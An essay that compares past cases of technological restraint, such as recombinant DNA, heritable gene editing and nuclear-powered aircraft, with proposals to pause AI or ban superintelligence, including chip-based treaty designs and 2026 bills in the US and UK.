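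In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 meeting. They included many more women, young researchers, social scientists and people from poorer countries than in 1975. Instead of one statement they produced 27 "entreaties", each of which needed the support of only a tenth of the participants. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) contrasts the 1975 scientists' promise about their own work, which the NIH could turn into binding conditions, with the 2025 entreaties, which were mostly requests for other people to act and so gave regulators no promise to build on.

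A voluntary pause would also be harder to organise now. An interviewee told Michigan Public (2025) that the tools are now so cheap and widespread that another meeting like the first is hard to imagine. Participants discussed Evo 2, an AI model that generates genetic sequences. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, its developers left known human viruses out of the training data as a precaution. Within a month of the model's release, a user had added the missing data and posted the result online.

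Cobb's main lesson from both meetings is that no technology is inevitable, because its development depends on choices about funding. But he adds that people have to debate a technology before it becomes commercial, and he thinks it is already too late to do much to restrict AI. Recombinant DNA offers some support for his point about timing, since Berg told Grace that people lost interest in banning the research once they saw it could make money.

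### Heritable gene editing: is the objection ethics or safety?

Neither meeting discussed altering human embryos. Heritable gene editing means changing the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos and then starting a pregnancy, so that the child's descendants may inherit the change. Ordinary gene therapy changes cells such as blood stem cells in a single patient.

In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues reviewed the policies of 96 countries. They found that 75 prohibited heritable gene editing, five of them with exceptions, and that none expressly permitted it. A 1997 European convention forbids the practice in countries that have ratified the convention, but no worldwide treaty does. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

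These rules did not prevent the first known attempt. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos his team had edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. The team had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but doctors already had safe ways to keep him from passing it on. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, and they may not have reached every cell. A third edited child was born later. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China has since made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime.

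In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable gene editing. They included Berg, as well as Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, who both helped develop CRISPR. They proposed that governments forbid all clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it first gave public notice, consulted other countries and found broad support at home. In May 2025, three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium. They had their own interest in one, since a scandal over edited babies could also damage ordinary gene therapy.

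Meanwhile, several American companies set out to make embryo editing a business, but two soon closed. According to a *Wired* report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, Bootstrap Bio closed in late 2025, and money problems and internal conflict caused the closures. Manhattan Genomics shut down in March 2026. Its co-founder Cathy Tie blamed "co-founder conflict" and started another company, Origin Genomics (Undark, 2026). By September 2026, Origin was testing its technology on cells in New York (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*).

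The other surviving company, Preventive, has raised about $30 million. Its early investors include Sam Altman, according to Particle News' *Altman and Armstrong Back Embryo Editing Startup Preventive*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. Preventive says it is doing only laboratory research and has no plans to start a pregnancy.

The start-up founders treat safety as the main obstacle. Preventive's chief executive, Lucas Harrington, says in Piquard (2026), *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies*, that embryo editing could become one of the century's most important health technologies "if proven to be safe". Many scientists have also raised objections that better technology could address. In 1995 Berg and Singer wrote that many scientists thought nobody should even consider altering the human germ line without clear medical benefit and complete assurance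 of safety. A moratorium of five or ten years makes most sense if its supporters think the answer to whether editing should be allowed could change.

Safety can't have been the only reason heritable gene editing was held back. Germany outlawed changes to the human germ line in 1990, more than twenty years before CRISPR, so lawmakers were not only reacting to the faults of today's tools. Many people also object that future generations can't consent to the changes, or fear a return to eugenics. According to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical Barriers* (2026), the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that the ethical case for prohibition would be much weaker if scientists could later reverse an edit.

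A less noticed reason heritable gene editing has been held back is that few people need it, which makes it less tempting than its fame suggests. Most couples who risk passing on a serious genetic disease can already have several embryos tested and choose one without the mutation.

It is not yet clear how much ethical objections, as opposed to safety concerns, are holding back heritable gene editing, because nobody has shown that the technique is safe enough to use. That may change soon. In June 2026 scientists reported editing human embryos at the single-cell stage, and others worried that the work could "open the floodgates" (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*). In October the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson called for standards backed by international oversight before the technology reaches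 clinics (*Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances*, 2026).

Some governments are also reconsidering their positions. South Africa's research ethics council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines, then withdrew it in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) reports that a national consultation on whether to allow the practice began in October. If a country permits heritable editing once it looks safe, the prohibition will have been a long delay.

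### Nuclear-powered aircraft: too heavy, then unnecessary

Starting in 1946, the United States spent about $1 billion over 15 years trying to build a nuclear-powered aircraft. A jet engine burns fuel to heat air, which rushes out of the back and pushes the plane forward. A reactor could supply the heat instead, which might let a bomber stay in the air for days without refuelling.

No American plane has ever flown on nuclear power. Between 1955 and 1957, a converted B-36 bomber made 47 flights with a working reactor aboard, but its conventional engines provided all the thrust. The flights tested how well shielding protected the crew, who sat in a compartment weighing about 11 tons and lined with lead and rubber. A second plane followed, carrying armed marines to seal off the area if the bomber crashed. Engineers in Idaho did run jet engines on heat from a reactor on the ground.

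Shielding was the hardest problem for nuclear-powered aircraft. A reactor gives off neutrons and gamma rays, and stopping them takes a thick layer of heavy material, which a submarine can carry much more easily than an aircraft can. Designers tried putting part of the shield around the reactor and the rest around the crew. This saved weight but let more radiation escape in other directions, which would have made the plane dangerous to service. A crash could also have scattered radioactive material over a wide area.

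In March 1961 President Kennedy cancelled the nuclear-powered aircraft programme, telling Congress that a militarily useful aircraft was still a remote prospect. By then the United States had long-range missiles on land and in submarines that could reach Soviet targets without the difficulties of nuclear-powered flight.

In an essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas attributes the cancellation of the nuclear-powered aircraft to cost and concerns about risk. Risk certainly mattered, since the aircraft needed a heavy shield to protect people from radiation. But officials had known about the danger from the start and still flew a live reactor over Texas and New Mexico. By 1961, however, missiles could do the aircraft's job. The case would probably fail AI Impacts' test for a resisted temptation, because the United States gave up an expensive aircraft that it no longer needed.

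The nuclear-powered aircraft offers one piece of evidence against the idea that rivalry always forces a state to pursue a technology. In December 1958 the magazine *Aviation Week* reported that the Soviet Union was already testing a nuclear-powered bomber. The report was false, but it increased the pressure for a crash programme, which President Eisenhower refused to start.

### Abandoned weapons that came back

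A nuclear-powered missile needs much less shielding than a crewed aircraft. From 1957 the United States worked on a nuclear-powered cruise missile that would have flown low, at about three times the speed of sound, and dropped hydrogen bombs along its route. In May 1964 engineers successfully ran its full-scale reactor in the Nevada desert for about five minutes. The Pentagon cancelled the project that July.

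Maas attributes this decision to risk and treaty commitments. The missile would have spread radiation along its path, possibly over allied countries, and nobody had found a safe way to test it in flight. But ballistic missiles had also made it unnecessary, as they had the nuclear-powered aircraft.

Russia later revived the idea with a nuclear-powered cruise missile called Burevestnik, which President Putin announced in 2018. In October 2025 Russia's top general, Valery Gerasimov, said that one had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. Norway's intelligence service confirmed a test launch in the Arctic, but the distance is Russia's own figure.

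Missile interceptors in space have made a similar return. In the late 1980s American scientists designed Brilliant Pebbles, a system of thousands of small satellites that would destroy enemy missiles by crashing into them. The United States cancelled it in 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed. A 1972 treaty with Moscow had also banned space-based defences against long-range missiles, but the United States withdrew from it in 2002. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to develop and deploy interceptors in space, as part of the missile shield now called Golden Dome. The US Space Force awarded the first contracts for prototypes that November.

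The two revivals are connected. Putin presented Burevestnik as an answer to American missile defences, and blamed the United States for leaving the 1972 treaty. By dropping that restraint, the United States gave Russia a reason to want a weapon that had seemed pointless in 1964, even though flying an unshielded reactor was still just as dangerous.

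## Do the conditions that made restraint possible hold for AGI?

According to Maas's Verfassungsblog essay, states and firms seem to have found it easier to give up a technology without waiting for others when development was long and might never pay off, when developers had nothing profitable to sell along the way, when a single institution owned the work, or when the public disliked the technology. In 2022 Maas found these conditions absent or weaker for AI. Public dislike of AI has since grown, at least in the United States, but the other conditions now look even further from being met.

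### Maas's conditions in 2026

The nuclear-powered aircraft fits Maas's list well. The US government worked on it for 15 years without a product to sell, and the president could end the programme with one decision. AI companies, by contrast, sell each model while they build the next. Fortune (2026) put the value of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, at almost $1 trillion in June. Income from current models helps pay for further development, and it gives investors and customers a reason to oppose a halt.

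The payoff is also less uncertain than it was in 2022. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the length of tasks that AI models can reliably complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months. Anthropic says the trend could stall but thinks this is unlikely. Investors who doubt that AGI is near can still profit from next year's model.

No single institution owns AI, either. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but let other countries continue, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

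Public aversion is the exception. Del Schlangen wrote in *Reason* in November 2026 that a national backlash against AI was already shaping policy for the next Congress. Public opposition helped end Sweden's bomb programme, but the opponents there included a powerful group inside the governing party. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, even from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. American public opinion also has no direct influence on companies in China.

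### The dispute over nuclear analogies

Many proposals for governing AI borrow from nuclear arms control. The security researchers Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject this approach in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Nuclear technology has one use of overriding strategic importance, they argue, while AI is a general-purpose technology that companies in every sector want. A bomb also needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which suppliers can refuse to sell. They see no equivalent input for AI. Chips come closest, but better algorithms can make up for worse chips, and anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it.

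Horowitz and Kahn also note that even the crudest nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually. If so, there is no obvious place to stop, because each slightly better model is worth having. They concede that superintelligence might be different and give whoever built it first a lasting advantage. This concession matters because most proposed bans aim at superintelligence, while Horowitz and Kahn mainly argue against attempts to stop ordinary AI from spreading. However, a lasting advantage would also make countries more eager to race.

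An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that nuclear technology has a hard line between civil and military programmes, because a power station needs neither bomb-grade uranium nor separated plutonium. AI has no such line. But the nuclear line is less sharp than the article suggests, since the same enrichment plant can make both reactor fuel and bomb material.

Comparing two technologies can be useful even where they differ. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and finds that many of the lessons don't depend on close similarity. Some works borrow concepts, such as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", an adaptation of nuclear deterrence in which rivals discourage each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to attack the data centres involved. Others draw warnings, as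 when Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals won't accept a proposal that locks in one country's lead. They also argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit the spread of the bomb. They don't expect a similar agreement on AI until the major powers share a view of what they would gain from restraint.

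Hatz gives a good reason to keep studying nuclear history, but little reason to think that AGI is governable. Several of the review's clearest lessons are about what would not work.

### Anthropic's offer to pause

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced AI development. It expects it would pause if other leading developers also paused in a way everyone could verify. It sees little value in pausing alone, which it thinks would mostly change who leads.

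Anthropic acknowledges that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and that they use general-purpose equipment. A company that secretly continued while others stopped could take the lead. Countries have built verification systems before, such as the one for the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, but these took decades of work and trust-building. "We don't have that long," Anthropic writes. A pause would also need agreed rules on what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes.

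Some responses questioned Anthropic's motives. Fortune noted that the company was urging a pause just as it prepared to go public, and in China, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed to the same timing. Anthropic may still be right about the risks, but such suspicion makes an agreement harder to reach, as it did when the Soviet Union considered an American plan in 1946.

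Goldstein (2026) supports the aim but thinks Anthropic understates the barriers, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Goldstein observes that Anthropic's analysis never mentions China, without which no global pause is possible.

The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group that opposes a pause, argues that even if governments could reliably detect cheating, they would have no way to enforce a pause on a country as powerful as themselves. The nuclear record supports this. The United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear facilities, but nobody could safely do the same to data centres in the United States or China. A pause between those two countries would therefore depend on both continuing to want it.

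### When the first failure might be the last

People could refuse many earlier technologies after seeing their effects. Governments negotiated the NPT more than twenty years after the United States had destroyed two cities with atomic bombs. But a serious failure with AGI might leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

Scher and colleagues argue that nobody anywhere can be allowed to build a superintelligence "even once". This is a much higher standard than nuclear agreements have met. They acknowledge that four more countries acquired nuclear weapons despite the NPT, so a treaty that worked as well as the NPT would fail by this standard.

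People have sometimes held back before any disaster, most clearly with recombinant DNA and heritable gene editing. But the pause on recombinant DNA was short, and few people needed heritable gene editing. AGI may also cause smaller accidents first, which could build support for restrictions as reactor accidents did for nuclear power. Nobody knows whether such warnings will come, or come early enough.

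### Chips and data centres as a chokepoint

Specialised chips are the best candidate for an AI equivalent of uranium, because developers need thousands of them to train a leading model and very few companies can make them. Nvidia dominates the design of these chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), many steps in this supply chain have only one to three companies. The specialised goods that nuclear exporters agree to control each have between six and 59 manufacturers.

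Horowitz and Kahn accept that the supply chain is concentrated but expect Chinese companies to catch up eventually. They also point to reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. Smuggling weakens the controls but doesn't make them useless, since a developer still has to gather thousands of chips in data centres and power them. Hatz reports two limits that Sastry and colleagues found in the comparison between chips and uranium. Chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and a developer can release a trained model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, which nobody can then take back. The release of weights matters less for a ban on creating superintelligence, because a superintelligence's weights can't be released until someone has trained it.

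The most detailed plan for using this chokepoint is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published at MIRI in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition, each with a veto. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs, and monitor those above 10²². The upper limit is low, about a quarter of the operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025.

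Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their maximum speed would take about four years to reach the prohibited level, so a small hidden cluster would be little use. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers.

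Limits on chips alone aren't enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. The draft therefore also bans some AI research. Its supporters would have to persuade governments to restrict the work of thousands or tens of thousands of scientists, a much broader restriction than biologists accepted in 1974, when they gave up a few types of experiment.

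Scher and colleagues model parts of their draft treaty on the NPT. As a precedent for banning something before it exists, they cite an international protocol on blinding laser weapons, which forbids countries from using or transferring lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. They admit that the protocol doesn't stop anyone from developing or testing such a laser. Armies could also keep using lasers for other purposes, so they gave up much less than AI companies would. According to the draft's commentary, precedents show that such measures are feasible but don't guarantee that they would work for AI.

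The political will for the agreement doesn't exist, as Scher and colleagues admit. They thought it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that better algorithms or new methods could make it ineffective. A country that left the agreement might also be able to build superintelligence quickly, because the chips would still exist.

### Is a ban so unusual?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think people exaggerate how hard it is to hold back technology. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that the United States already restricts drugs, housing, nuclear power and hairdressing. They think it restricts many of these too much, and that it would be absurd to restrict them while leaving superintelligence alone. A ban could also be narrow enough for people to keep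 today's chatbots and self-driving cars, and most would notice only that ChatGPT changed less often.

These examples show that governments often hold back valuable things. But the examples are national rules, and most set conditions for an activity instead of forbidding it. American drug regulation protects American patients whatever other countries do, whereas a ban on superintelligence fails if one capable country ignores it.

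Yudkowsky and Soares reply that no country would want superintelligence if its leaders understood that it would kill everyone, including them. If every leader believed this, giving up superintelligence would take little self-denial. But experts disagree widely about the danger, and the least worried leader or company could still go ahead.

### Comparing AGI with the earlier cases

The number of actors able to build a technology changes over time. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, US defence secretary Robert McNamara expected in the 1960s that eight more states might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973, which would have brought the total to twelve.

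| Technology | Expected payoff | Chokepoint | Ease of detection | Capable actors | Harm shown beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Moderate; inspectors missed some secret plants | About 12 states by 1960s estimates; 31 by 2012 | Not before the first bombs; yes before the NPT |
| Biological weapons | Low for most states | None | Hard | Many states | Yes, in Japanese attacks on China |
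| Recombinant DNA | High for science, later for business | Research funding | Easy among scientists who publish | Many laboratories | No |
| Heritable gene editing | Modest, as few couples need it | None | Hard before a birth | Many laboratories and clinics | Not before most of the early bans |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | High at first, low once missiles existed | Reactors and state funding | Moderate | Two states | Radiation danger known, but no disaster |
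| AGI | Very high, with income along the way | Advanced chips | Easy for large data centres, hard for what they are doing | Roughly 5–10 companies, mostly American or Chinese | Not on the scale people fear |

AGI looks most like nuclear weapons. Both offer very large benefits and have a chokepoint, and the number of actors capable of building AGI is similar to the number McNamara expected in the 1960s to be capable of building nuclear weapons. The comparison is only partly encouraging for AGI governance, because controls on nuclear material helped limit how many countries got the bomb but didn't stop the first ones from building it. McNamara also feared that the cost of nuclear weapons might fall by a factor of two to five, while the computation needed for a given AI model falls by a factor of about three every year.

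When most actors gave up a technology in the past, they usually expected little from it. This suggests that payoff matters most, but five cases can't prove it, because the table's five columns could be weighted to fit almost any set of outcomes. For example, chokepoints can explain why biological weapons were harder to control than nuclear ones, and payoff can explain why fewer countries wanted biological weapons. The outcomes also differ in kind, from a seven-month pause to a cancelled aircraft, and all five technologies are in the table because somebody held them back.

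### The attempts to ban superintelligence

Politicians in the United States and Britain tried to ban superintelligence in 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios (*Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). In March he had proposed slowing AI by restricting a physical input, data centers (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). In September he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial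 Superintelligence*).

According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill's definition of superintelligence includes AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across many tasks, so it would cover AGI too. Schlangen argues in *Reason* that it would even outlaw current models. The bill bans any system with a "precursor" trait, such as the ability to automate AI research, and its sponsors say that existing models can already do this. The objection is fair, but nobody knows exactly where superintelligence begins, so any ban that leaves a margin of safety will probably cover some useful systems.

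The bill is unlikely to pass, and it will lapse when the current session of Congress ends in early January 2027. In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, covering only AI systems that build better AI, and said it might attract Republican support.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. The campaign group behind it, ControlAI, wrote a draft text that aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence in the United Kingdom (*Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*). More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They also asked him to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. The government refused to support the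 bill but was considering narrower measures against national security risks, according to Figueiredo (2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November, but bills from individual MPs very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*).

Sobel also chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which called for a broader AI law and a single regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go, according to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026).
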